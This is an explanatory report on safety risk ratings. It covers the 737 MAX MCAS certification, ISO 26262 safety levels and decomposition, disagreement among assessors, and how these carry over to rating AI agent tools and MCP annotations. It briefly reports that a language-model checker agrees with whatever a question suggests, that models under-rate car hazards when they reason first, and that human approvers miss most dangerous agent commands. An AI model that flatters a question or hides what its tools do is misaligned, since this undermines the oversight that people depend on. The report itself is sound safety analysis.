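Boeing's chief engineer on the 737 MAX told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a ten-second delay could be catastrophic.

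### Two crashes and the official accounts

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a sensor wrongly reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

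The false readings also set off several other warnings. Boeing's simulator tests had left these out, so the tests couldn't show whether a crew would pick out the stabilizer problem among them. NTSB investigators described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot.

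A different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft a day earlier. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to switch off power to the stabilizer. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning. The earlier flight shows that pilots could recover, but it hardly supports a rating that depended on two pilots doing so within seconds.

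More than two months after the first crash, the FAA began its own detailed analysis of MCAS. Several FAA certification engineers then saw "a full picture of how MCAS worked" for the first time, according to the Inspector General's findings quoted in The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how boeing played down MCAS*. In a February 2019 draft report, the FAA noted gaps in what Boeing had provided but identified no rule violations.

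Later investigations also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Inspector General concluded that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, two senior House Republicans wrote that officials had followed the process of the time but had relied on assumptions that now needed review. The committee's Democratic staff saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months as proof that the system itself was flawed. The two sides differ over blame, but both accounts imply that compliance was not enough to make the aircraft safe.

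Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that Boeing said in 2020 it was committed to transparency with the FAA and had made "robust improvements" to the flight controls. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), its account of the aircraft's return to service, lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation as the first two safety issues. Boeing's engineers had raised both issues before the FAA certified the aircraft.

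### Three causes of the wrong rating

Boeing's ratings were too low from the start because the company assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly. A second sensor would have made safety less dependent on that response, and tests with ordinary crews and all the warnings active might have shown that the assumption was wrong. The shop would make the same mistake if it rated its refund tool low-risk because an employee approves each refund, without checking whether employees catch fraudulent ones.

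**Boeing didn't redo the rating after the redesign.** The redesign should have triggered a new assessment, but that alone might not have produced a higher rating. When Boeing's engineers discussed repeated activation in June 2016, they used the same assumption about pilots and concluded that nothing needed to change. A new assessment would also have had to test that assumption. Raising the limit on the shop's refund tool from $50 to $5,000 would be a comparable change, so the shop would need a rule that any increase in what a tool can do requires a new rating.

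The House report calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributes this to the agency being too close to the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more careful about delegation, which most aviation authorities use to get expertise they lack. The team wrote that with adequate oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work independently. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

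The evidence mostly supports the team's view. If the FAA had kept all 91 certification plans instead of delegating some to Boeing, its 24 engineers would have had more to read, but the documents would still have left out the ten-second test and the larger stabilizer movement. Delegation did make these omissions harder to correct, because the people who knew about the test worked for Boeing and had no specific duty to report it. Congress has since tightened the rules on delegation.

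The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. An informed reviewer might still have accepted the four-second assumption, since it came from the FAA's own guidance. But a reviewer who also knew about the ten-second test would have had a specific reason to question the rating. A directory that reviews the shop's lookup tool from its description and a read-only label is in much the same position as the FAA's engineers. Even with more reviewers, it could miss the overwritten email address unless they can see the code or test what the tool changes.

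## How do carmakers set and lower safety levels?

Boeing's ratings for MCAS depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Carmakers score this kind of assumption separately. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate how well a driver could cope with a malfunction. If drivers could cope easily, the system gets a lower safety level.

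ISO 26262 is voluntary, but following it can help a carmaker in court. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that carmakers in the EU are liable for harm from a defect even if they weren't at fault. Some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the carmaker can prove that nobody could have found the defect with the technology of the time. Schildbach describes the standard as a more or less complete record of that technology.

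### From a malfunction to a level

The hazard analysis has five steps:

1. The carmaker defines a function and lists the ways it could malfunction.
2. Its engineers consider each malfunction in different driving situations. A malfunction that could injure someone in a particular situation is a hazardous event.
3. They rate each event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).
4. The three ratings determine the event's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), or show that ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.
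5. The engineers write a safety goal, usually to prevent the malfunction, and give it the event's level. A goal that covers several events takes the highest of their levels.

Severity runs from S1, for light injuries, to S3, for injuries that may be fatal. Exposure runs from E1, for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for those that arise on almost every drive. Controllability runs from C1, for events that drivers can easily control, to C3, for events in which fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. Each scale also has a zero, and a zero on any of them gives QM. Otherwise the engineers look up the level in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers:

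| S + E + C | Level | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

Suppose a car has an electric motor inside each front wheel. On a motorway, one motor suddenly delivers too much power and pulls the car to one side. The crash could kill someone (S3), people often drive on motorways (E4), and fewer than 90% of drivers could stay in their lane (C3). The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. If the carmaker limits the motors so that a faulty one pulls less hard, and at least 90% of drivers could then steer back in time, controllability improves to C2. The total falls to 9 and the level to ASIL C. Krisper says in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) that a drop from D to C halves the development effort, but cites no data.

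The carmaker's own engineers normally do this analysis. Germany's car industry association publishes a catalogue of driving situations with exposure ratings, but much of the rest is expert judgement. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) cites a rule in the 2018 edition that engineers must choose the higher rating when they have reasonable doubt. It also quotes earlier research that found cost pressure always pushes the industry towards lower levels.

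Controllability can make a large difference to the safety level even when an accident could be fatal. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for the US road-safety regulator, describes a car that leaves a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on. Because of the limits of its radar, the car may not slow enough and could hit the vehicle ahead. The event is rated S3 and E2, and the standard's examples suggest C0 or C1 when a driver-assistance system is unavailable. Either value gives QM, whereas C3 would give ASIL B.

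Van Eikema Hommes questions whether any evidence shows that drivers would cope so easily. Another driving situation could still give the hazard a higher level, because the worst situation determines the level. But without good data on exposure and controllability, Van Eikema Hommes considers it most cautious to use severity alone, as aircraft developers do for software.

### What a higher level requires

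The standard lists development methods and marks how strongly it recommends each one at each level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives error-handling software as an example. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended technique is graceful degradation, giving up some functions to keep the essential ones running. ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy, a separate channel that does the same job.

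Hardware must also stay within a failure limit, which according to Schildbach is 10 failures per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 at ASIL B and C. As in aircraft, software has no such limit, and its level determines how carefully developers write and test it.

Every requirement that engineers derive from a safety goal has the same level as the goal. Programs that share a computer must all meet the highest level among them, unless the developer can show that they can't interfere with each other. An entertainment program that shares a computer with the braking software could therefore have to be developed as strictly as that software.

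### When the supplier doesn't know the car

A chip maker may sell the same processor for use in brakes, airbags and windows. The hazardous events depend on what the processor controls, so the chip maker can't rate them. Instead, it assumes safety requirements and a safety level, and develops the processor to meet them. The industry calls such a product a safety element out of context.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) uses the term "ASIL capability" for a product's ability to meet assumed requirements at a given level, so an ASIL D capable processor is not safe in every car. The supplier records its assumptions in a safety manual, and the carmaker has to check them against the real design. In Schildbach's example, the manual gives the processor a failure rate of 3 per billion hours. If the processor is part of an ASIL D system, which is allowed 10, the carmaker has 7 left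 for the rest of the hardware.

Developers of agent tools also don't know where their products will run. They could publish their assumptions in a similar way, instead of a risk rating meant to apply everywhere. The refund tool's developer might say that the tool is suitable for unattended use only if the payment company caps each refund and the agent can't edit customer records. The shop's lookup tool breaks the second condition. The shop wouldn't learn this from the lookup tool's read-only label, but the condition would give it a reason to test that tool.

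### Sharing a requirement between two parts

A carmaker can also lower the level of individual parts through ASIL decomposition, which gives one safety requirement to two redundant parts. Each part can then have a lower level because both must fail before the system breaks the requirement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) sets out the permitted combinations:

| Original level | Levels of the two parts |
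|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |

When carmakers split a safety requirement between two parts, the parts' levels add up to the original level, counting QM as 0 and levels A to D as 1 to 4. Each part must also be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise both keep the original level.

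*Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) assigns ASIL D to the goal of preventing an electric car's battery from catching fire. Suppose the carmaker derives from this goal a requirement to disconnect the battery before it overheats. That requirement inherits ASIL D. If the carmaker installs two units, each with its own temperature sensor, processor and switch, and either can disconnect the battery, it can develop each unit to ASIL B. It labels the units B(D) to show the original level.

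Now suppose both sensors send their readings through the same multiplexer, a component that lets several signals share one path. If the multiplexer gets stuck and keeps passing on an old, cool reading, neither unit will disconnect an overheating battery. According to the battery review, a shared multiplexer can defeat ASIL D in this way.

Comparing the two readings wouldn't reveal the fault, because they would match. ISO's 2018 vocabulary describes a similar problem in a system that switches to a safe state when two temperature sensors differ by at least 5 °C. If both sensors are wrong by a similar amount, the system doesn't detect the error.

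Two copies of the same program are generally not independent enough either, because they contain the same bugs. Schildbach cites research showing that separate teams writing versions of the same software were likely to make the same errors.

### Sound uses and misuses

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists three problems that decomposition can solve: a part may be too complex to meet a high level, meeting it may cost too much, or the part's developers may not have followed ISO 26262. One solution is to develop the complex part to QM and add a monitor that meets the full original level. ISO recommends giving the monitor the higher level because it is usually smaller and simpler than the part it monitors. The shop could treat its agent the same way, relying on the payment company's refund cap and not on the language model's judgement.

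Misuse of ASIL decomposition often starts when engineers want a lower level and look for a split that gives them one. FS Micro's *Article #299*, a blog post from a Japanese functional-safety company, says people in the industry often ask how to split an ASIL D goal into ASIL B parts before checking whether the design has independent parts. The post discusses a 2012 paper by Ward and Crozier, *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, in which they prefer the name "requirements decomposition".

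*Article #303* (sakurai, 2020), a later post on the blog, retells one of the paper's examples. A car steers with both its front and rear wheels, and an ASIL D requirement says that a steering failure must never leave it without directional control. An engineer assigns ASIL C to the front steering and ASIL A to the rear. The levels add up correctly, but if the front wheels jam hard to the left, the rear wheels can't keep the car on course. The front and rear steering also take commands from the same control unit, so the split fails both conditions.

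The same post describes a mistake in calculating how often two parts will both fail. Suppose each part fails once in a million hours. Multiplying the two rates suggests a double failure once in a trillion hours, but the units are wrong, because the result is per hour squared. Sakurai's formula also multiplies by the car's lifetime. For a lifetime of 10,000 hours, it gives:

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 1/100,000,000 per hour

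The double failure is therefore 10,000 times as likely as first calculated. Decomposition also doesn't relax the hardware failure targets, and it may not save money. Krisper says the need for independent, redundant and diverse parts raises costs tremendously.

### Do ratings get too much attention?

Ellims and Monkhouse argue in *Agonising over ASILs* that the emphasis on ratings is misplaced and may even be counterproductive. They wrote the paper while working at Protean Electric, a supplier of in-wheel motors. A high ASIL requires a process that is good at finding errors, but engineers can recognise an error only if they know what the system should do. Even perfect ASIL D work can produce an unsafe system if the safety goal is wrong, which is the kind of problem MCAS had.

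They also find the scores hard to assign consistently. Almost any crash at speed could kill someone, which suggests S3. But fewer than 10% of the accidents in the data they cite caused critical or fatal injuries, so an engineer who relied on averages might never choose S3.

Exposure depends on how narrowly engineers define the situation. Cyclists rarely ride on motorways, so a fault that endangers a cyclist there could reasonably get a low rating. But a team could keep adding conditions until almost any event looked rare, which Ellims and Monkhouse call "salami slicing". Severity may also rise as the situation narrows, because the remaining accidents may be worse than average.

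For a given situation, severity and exposure are largely fixed. The supplier can mainly influence controllability, but it can't change how drivers react. In the research that Ellims and Monkhouse review, braking reaction times ranged from 0.32 to more than 4 seconds, and many drivers didn't brake at all in an emergency. Drivers usually react faster when steering against a sudden sideways pull because they respond automatically, as they do to a gust of wind.

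Protean deliberately caused motor faults in 89 trial runs and found reaction times broadly consistent with a reflex of under half a second. It set the limit for a faulty motor's sideways pull at the point where the car would reach the edge of its lane. Engineers can test a limit like this directly, which they can't do with an ASIL.

The trials are weak evidence about ordinary drivers, because the paper doesn't report who was driving or whether they expected a fault, and Protean had a commercial interest in showing that drivers could control its motors. The central argument doesn't depend on the trials, though. Although a rating can't correct a bad safety goal, trying to rate controllability can help a team find a better one, as seems to have happened at Protean.

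### Can engineers add the scores?

Krisper objects to adding the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, because they are ordinal scales, which put things in order without showing how far apart they are. E4 means more frequent than E3, but the scale doesn't show how much more. Adding these ratings is like adding a runner's finishing places in two races, which ignores whether each race was close.

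As a result, very different risks can get the same level. If controllability is C3, a possible death in a situation that arises a few times a year (S3, E2) totals 8. A light injury in a situation that arises on almost every drive (S1, E4) also totals 8, so both are ASIL B. Whether they deserve equal treatment depends on how many light injuries are as bad as one death, and the standard's table implies an unstated answer to that question.

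Small differences in wording can also change the level. The exposure rating E2 covers situations that arise a few times a year, and E3 covers those that arise once a month or more, so a situation that arises six times a year could get either rating. Engineers can measure exposure by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts, and the two methods may give different ratings.

Adding the scores can be defended mathematically if every step on every scale multiplies the risk by the same amount, because it then works like adding logarithms. Krisper accepts that the scales are roughly logarithmic, but the steps must also be equal across all three. It is hard to see how anyone could show that going from severe to fatal injury multiplies the risk by as much as going from monthly to daily driving.

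A more practical defence is that a shared scale makes judgements comparable. If a carmaker and a supplier choose different levels, they can see whether they disagree about how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises or how easily the driver could avoid harm. This works only if people use the scale consistently, but Schranner and colleagues warn that ratings vary between assessors and even when the same assessor repeats a rating.

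Krisper, who is helping to develop a quantitative tool, would replace the scores with numerical ranges and simulations. That would make uncertainty visible, but engineers would still need a source for the numbers. Van Eikema Hommes notes that realistic controllability tests need design details that usually don't exist when engineers assign the ASIL. At that stage, the three scores are more useful as a record of separate judgements than as a measurement of risk. The shop should likewise record why it gave a tool its tier, so that someone can challenge the reason as well as the tier.

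### Controllability when nobody is watching

ISO defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". Schildbach concludes that highly automated vehicles will generally be rated C3 for controllability, because the person inside may be unable to drive. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) suggests lowering the safety level by giving a person the chance to intervene, or by reducing exposure, for example by keeping automated cars in sunny, dry places.

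The shop's refund tool would also be C3 if the agent used it overnight and the money left before anyone saw the request. If the agent issued refunds all day, exposure would be E4. These scores add up to 7, so the level would depend only on severity: ASIL B for S1, C for S2 and D for S3. The car standard covers only injuries, so the shop would need its own severity scale for lost money and exposed data.

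Having an employee approve each call doesn't necessarily make a tool more controllable. In the Anthropic test described earlier, people stopped only about 14% of dangerous commands. That is a percentage of commands, while the car standard uses a percentage of drivers, but it is still far below the 90% needed for C2. To claim a better score, the shop would have to test its own employees, for example by planting fraudulent refund requests and counting how many they caught.

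The employee must also notice the problem in time and be able to correct it. A driver feels the car pull to one side, but an employee gets no such signal when an email address is overwritten. If the payment company held each refund for a day, employees would have more time, but they would still need a reason to look.

An automatic refund cap is different because it works without a person's reaction. Schranner and colleagues explain that, as under IEC 62304, a system's internal safety mechanisms don't lower its rating. The shop could still use the cap and an employee's approval as redundant safeguards if they were independent. A software rule and an employee would not be independent if both checked a request against the customer's record, because the lookup tool can change that record.

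## How often do assessors disagree or get the tier wrong?

Schranner and colleagues warned that two engineers can rate the same car hazard differently, and that one engineer may not give it the same rating twice. If competent assessors would give a tool different tiers, whether its calls run unattended depends partly on who rated it. Researchers have measured how much safety engineers and language models disagree, and how often the descriptions and labels that assessors rely on are false.

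### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two assessors rate the same. This percentage can be high by chance when most items belong at one level. Suppose two employees sort 100 tools into low and high risk, and each picks 90 at random to label low. On average, they will both choose low for 81 tools and both choose high for one, so they will agree on 82%.

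Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two assessors, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the employees agree on 82 tools, the number expected by chance, and 1 if they agree on all 100. If they agree on 91, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it works for more than two assessors. Analysts can weight either statistic so that a disagreement between "safe" and "critical" counts for more than one between neighbouring levels.

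Assessors can have a high agreement score and still be wrong. If the shop's lookup tool is mislabeled as read-only and three people all believe the label, they will all give the tool the same wrong tier.

### Safety experts with and without rules

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested whether written rules would make experts' ratings more consistent. All 12 participants had experience of automotive safety assessment, and eight had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. They worked in three groups of four and rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod, a small vehicle with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. The pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist in one event and brakes when it shouldn't in the other.

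Each group had 25 minutes per round to agree on severity, exposure and controllability, which together give the ASIL. The organisers reshuffled the groups after rounds 1 and 3 but kept the same moderator at each table. Before round 3 they handed out rules for severity and controllability. For example, a collision between a pedestrian and a pod travelling faster than 16 km/h was rated S2 if the pedestrian was approaching at under 2 km/h, and S3 if the pedestrian was approaching faster than 2 km/h.

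| Round | Rules provided | Levels for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Levels for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | No agreement, up to two steps apart | A, A, A |

In round 2, three groups rated the same collision for the same vehicle. Two thought it needed the second-strictest level in the standard, and the third thought it needed no safety requirements from the standard.

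The change from round 2 to round 3 is the fairest test of the rules, because the groups stayed the same. The gap between the highest and lowest level narrowed from three steps to two for the collision, but widened from one step to two for the braking. All the groups rated the collision's severity S3 in round 2, but two moved to S2 under the rules. Controllability ratings became more scattered for both events.

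The agreement on unintended braking in round 4 is also weaker than it looks, because the groups reached the same level partly through disagreements that cancelled out. Two groups rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. ASIL A requires the severity, exposure and controllability scores to add up to 7, so the third group must have given a lower score than the others for exposure or controllability.

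Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4. But the groups' exposure ratings varied widely, and for the collision they varied more than the severity or controllability ratings. The organisers had also shortened the rules to fit the workshop, leaving out details such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side, and the groups filled these gaps with their own assumptions. One group said that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently.

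The experiment is too small to give a reliable rate of disagreement, as it had only three groups and two events. No comparison group did four rounds without rules, so the final agreement could be explained by practice or by moderators carrying arguments from one round to the next. No one tested whether the ratings were right. The organisers told participants not to question the rules, and some of the rules look odd. For example, a pod with strong brakes and an obstacle less than 6 metres and one second away was rated harder to control below 11 km/h than between 11 and 16 km/h.

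Khastgir and colleagues cite a review of risk analysis in other fields that also found significant differences between teams. The reviewers argued that making everyone use one method would make the results more consistent without making them accurate. The more useful lesson for the shop is that unstated assumptions can cause disagreement. Two employees might rate the refund tool differently because only one of them knows that the payment company caps refunds. Writing down the cap would resolve that difference in a way that a stricter definition of "high risk" wouldn't.

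### Models rating tools from their descriptions

The ratings that Li and colleagues collected for 6,108 tools allow a similar comparison between models. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen each read a tool's name and description and rated the tool from 1 to 5. When all three agreed, their rating became the released label. When they differed by one level, the researchers used the middle of the three ratings, and they reviewed larger differences themselves.

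| Collection | Tools | Krippendorff's alpha | All three agreed | One level apart | Two or more levels apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraTool | 2,032 | 0.523 | 45.7% | 37.7% | 16.6% |
| Seal-Tools | 4,076 | 0.856 | 84.4% | 4.8% | 10.8% |

The same models rated both collections using the same rubric. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the tools in UltraTool being more varied and having vaguer descriptions than those in Seal-Tools, which read like standard software documentation. High agreement on one collection is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on another. The models disagreed less often on Seal-Tools, but usually by a wider margin. Of the 636 tools they disagreed on, 440 had ratings at least two levels apart.

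A researcher who hadn't seen the released labels then rated 150 tools chosen at random. The researcher's rating matched the label exactly for 60.0% of the tools and was within one level of it for 77.3%. The ratings for the other 34 tools differed from the labels by at least two levels.

About 62% of all the released labels are L1, so someone who rated every tool L1 without reading anything would have matched them about as often as the researcher, who matched 60%. Someone who rated every tool L2 would have come within one level for 98%. The researcher did distinguish between tools, and the weighted kappa of 0.362 reflects that, but it is still much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

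Most of the large disagreements involved tools whose descriptions didn't make clear whether they could reach personal, financial or health data. The researcher assumed they might and chose a higher level. One person's ratings can't establish which side was right. If the researcher was right, the released labels for these tools are too low.

Such disputes are partly about policy. A description such as "returns customer details" could refer to a list of names or to medical records, and the wording doesn't show which. An organisation could treat unclear access as sensitive and accept more approval prompts as a result. It would have to apply that rule often, because tool descriptions rarely discuss security. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that only 7% of descriptions and under 2% of parameter descriptions did so.

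### Models and filters that read the code

Access to the code removes some of this uncertainty. Yao and colleagues had two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, read the source code of 366 tools and classify each as destructive or not. A tool counted as destructive if any call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models agreed on 89% of the tools, with a kappa of 0.70, and a third model classified the rest.

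Two people checked a sample of 60. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those, for a kappa of 0.75. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. If the people were right, these mistakes would give the user extra prompts but wouldn't let a dangerous call through.

These scores are higher than Li and colleagues', but choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among five levels, so the code may not account for the whole difference. The same models did even better on a factual question, how each tool's code asks for confirmation. They matched the people on 58 of 60 tools and were right in all 54 test cases where the researchers had fixed the answer in advance. They agreed with the people less often when they had to judge whether an effect counted as harm.

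Simple filters do much worse. To find candidates for their study, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that looked for warning signs such as "delete" or "send" in a tool's name, a destructive label, or a description calling the action permanent. They then listed every tool in 40 code repositories to see what the program had missed. It had flagged 54 of the 319 destructive tools, found another 134 without recognising them as destructive, and failed to find the other 131 in the code at all. A company that required approval only for tools with alarming names would probably miss many destructive ones.

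### Models rating car hazards

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a task closer to the one in the experts' workshop. They collected 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects and used 1,000 of them for the test. Each model was given a description of the driving situation and three worked examples, and had to choose the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, which determined the ASIL.

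The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, so rare levels count as much as common ones. A level's F1 score combines the share of the model's assignments to that level that are correct with the share of cases belonging at that level that the model identifies. A perfect score is 1.

GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.261, and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few crude rules. Their rule for controllability gave C2 if the car had no driver or the other road user was too close, and C0 otherwise. The rules scored 0.171 for the ASIL, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and for controllability alone they scored higher than 13 of the 18.

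The models were worst at rating controllability, where the best score was 0.216, compared with 0.514 for severity. In one case, a car was slowing down from 40 km/h at a junction while a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user crossed 33 metres ahead. The experts considered this easy for a driver to control and assigned ASIL B. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but judged the situation barely controllable, which raised the level to D. This error would have made unnecessary work for the carmaker but wouldn't have made the car less safe.

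The opposite error became much more common when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A to C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for ASIL C, the most serious level in the data, from 10.8% to 39.2%. A carmaker that followed those ratings would drop the standard's safety requirements for hazards that experts thought needed them.

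Ordinary accuracy can hide this change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the right level in 38.7% of cases without written reasoning and 44.6% with it, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202. This is probably because QM is common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often gets more answers right while missing more real hazards. Anyone who uses a model to rate tools has the same problem, since most tools are low-risk, and should count the dangerous tools it rates too low separately from its other mistakes.

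Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them, but their results support only part of this. Most models were good at identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1 for describing the chain of events that led to the hazard.

All 3,000 cases involve the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, so the scores may not apply to faulty brakes or steering, let alone to agent tools. The models are also older than those Yao and colleagues used, and newer ones may do better.

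The correct answers were themselves expert judgements. Two engineers reviewed each case, and a senior colleague settled any disagreements. The two engineers agreed about 90% of the time, far more often than the groups in the pod workshop. But they had trained together on the definitions and were checking existing assessments. Starting from someone else's rating probably makes agreement easier, so the 90% may overstate how often two teams working separately would choose the same level.

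### When the description is false

Even a perfect assessor can choose the wrong tier if the tool's description is false. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tools' descriptions disagree with their code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of the tools had usable descriptions. An automated checker based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a mismatch in 1,907 of these, or 11.2%.

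About 35% of servers had at least one mismatch, but the 8% of servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all mismatches. A deployer who finds one false description on a server therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

Many mismatches wouldn't change a tool's tier. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that included a feature the code lacked. If a file search tool is described as covering cloud storage but searches only the local disk, the main harm is a worse answer. The same kind of error is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool required the user to approve each order to a financial exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately.

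Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as only saving generated code to a file but also changed the file's permissions. The shop's lookup tool would belong in this group because its description doesn't mention overwriting the email address. These 470 tools are just under 3% of those with usable descriptions, but more tools may have hidden effects because Shi and colleagues counted each case only under its main type.

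The checker's results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. They tested three versions on 400 tools that they had also checked by hand:

| What the model had to decide | Share of real mismatches found | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the description is consistent with the code | 47.2% | 95.9% |
| Whether the description is inconsistent with the code | 100% | 78.8% |
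| Both, with a third prompt to settle conflicts | 97.5% | 96.0% |

The first two questions are logically equivalent, but the same model found more than twice as many mismatches when asked the second. Shi and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a question suggests. A directory that asked a model to confirm that a tool is safe could get a more favourable answer than one that asked it to look for problems.

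For the main study, Shi and colleagues used the combined version. Its 97.5% is too optimistic as an estimate of how many mismatches the checker found across all the tools. The test sample contained 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full set it passed almost eight tools for every one it flagged. The tools it wrongly passed should therefore count for much more. The manual check found that 192 of the 200 flagged tools had a real mismatch, and so did five of the 200 passed tools. Applying these rates to the full set gives:

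- Real mismatches found: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- Mismatches missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- Share found: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

By this estimate, about 2,200 tools, or 13% of those with usable descriptions, have a false or incomplete description. The uncertainty is wide because the estimated number of missed mismatches depends on just five tools. The 95% range for the share of mismatches found is roughly 68% to 92%, which would put the true mismatch rate between about 12% and 16%.

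An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (2026), examined 10,240 servers for the same problem. Shi and colleagues rebuilt its method and ran it on the 197 real mismatches in their own sample. It found 90, while their checker found 192. The comparison favours their checker, because all but five of those mismatches were in the sample as a result of that checker flagging them.

All these checks require the source code, so the shop could run one on a tool it had downloaded, but not on a remote server whose operator keeps the code private.

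### How accurate are the annotations?

A tool's description can be wrong while its annotations are right, so the rate of false descriptions doesn't give the rate of false annotations. The most common problem with annotations is that they are missing. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers make annotations look more common than they are.

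In Afsar's sample, every server that offered tools had labelled either all of them or none. When a label is missing, MCP's cautious defaults lead clients to rate any tool that only reads public data as riskier than it is, even though nobody has mislabelled it.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of false labels comes from Yao and colleagues, who estimate that in 5.4% of tool and application pairs, a destructive tool would escape even a cautious default because of its label. Every application would treat a given tool the same way under that default, so about 5.4% of the destructive tools were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own.

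That figure is probably too low, because the program that selected these tools used destructive labels as one of its warning signs and so was more likely to pick up tools with correct labels. When Yao and colleagues added the destructive tools it had missed, the share rose to at least 10.6%.

The share of destructive tools wrongly labelled safe is higher still among those that have a relevant label. By the same study's estimates, about 20% of destructive tools have a correct destructive label and no confirmation step. Slightly under 10% have some kind of confirmation step, and an unknown number of those also have labels. Even if all of them were correctly labelled, about a quarter of the destructive tools with a relevant label would be wrongly labelled safe. This figure is rough, because the 95% range for the 20% estimate is 6% to 44%.

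Some of these labels are disputed rather than plainly false. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, so the shop's email tool would be counted as an error even if its author had followed MCP's wording and set `destructiveHint` to false. The human check also suggests that about 12% of the tools counted as destructive are reversible or harmless.

A client can avoid much of this dispute by skipping the approval prompt only for tools labelled read-only and ignoring claims that a tool is non-destructive. Yao and colleagues point out that this would catch tools falsely labelled non-destructive but would also produce more prompts. In the shop, the client would ask for approval before running the email tool, whichever definition the tool's author had followed, but it would still run the lookup tool without asking.

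## How are risk levels gamed?

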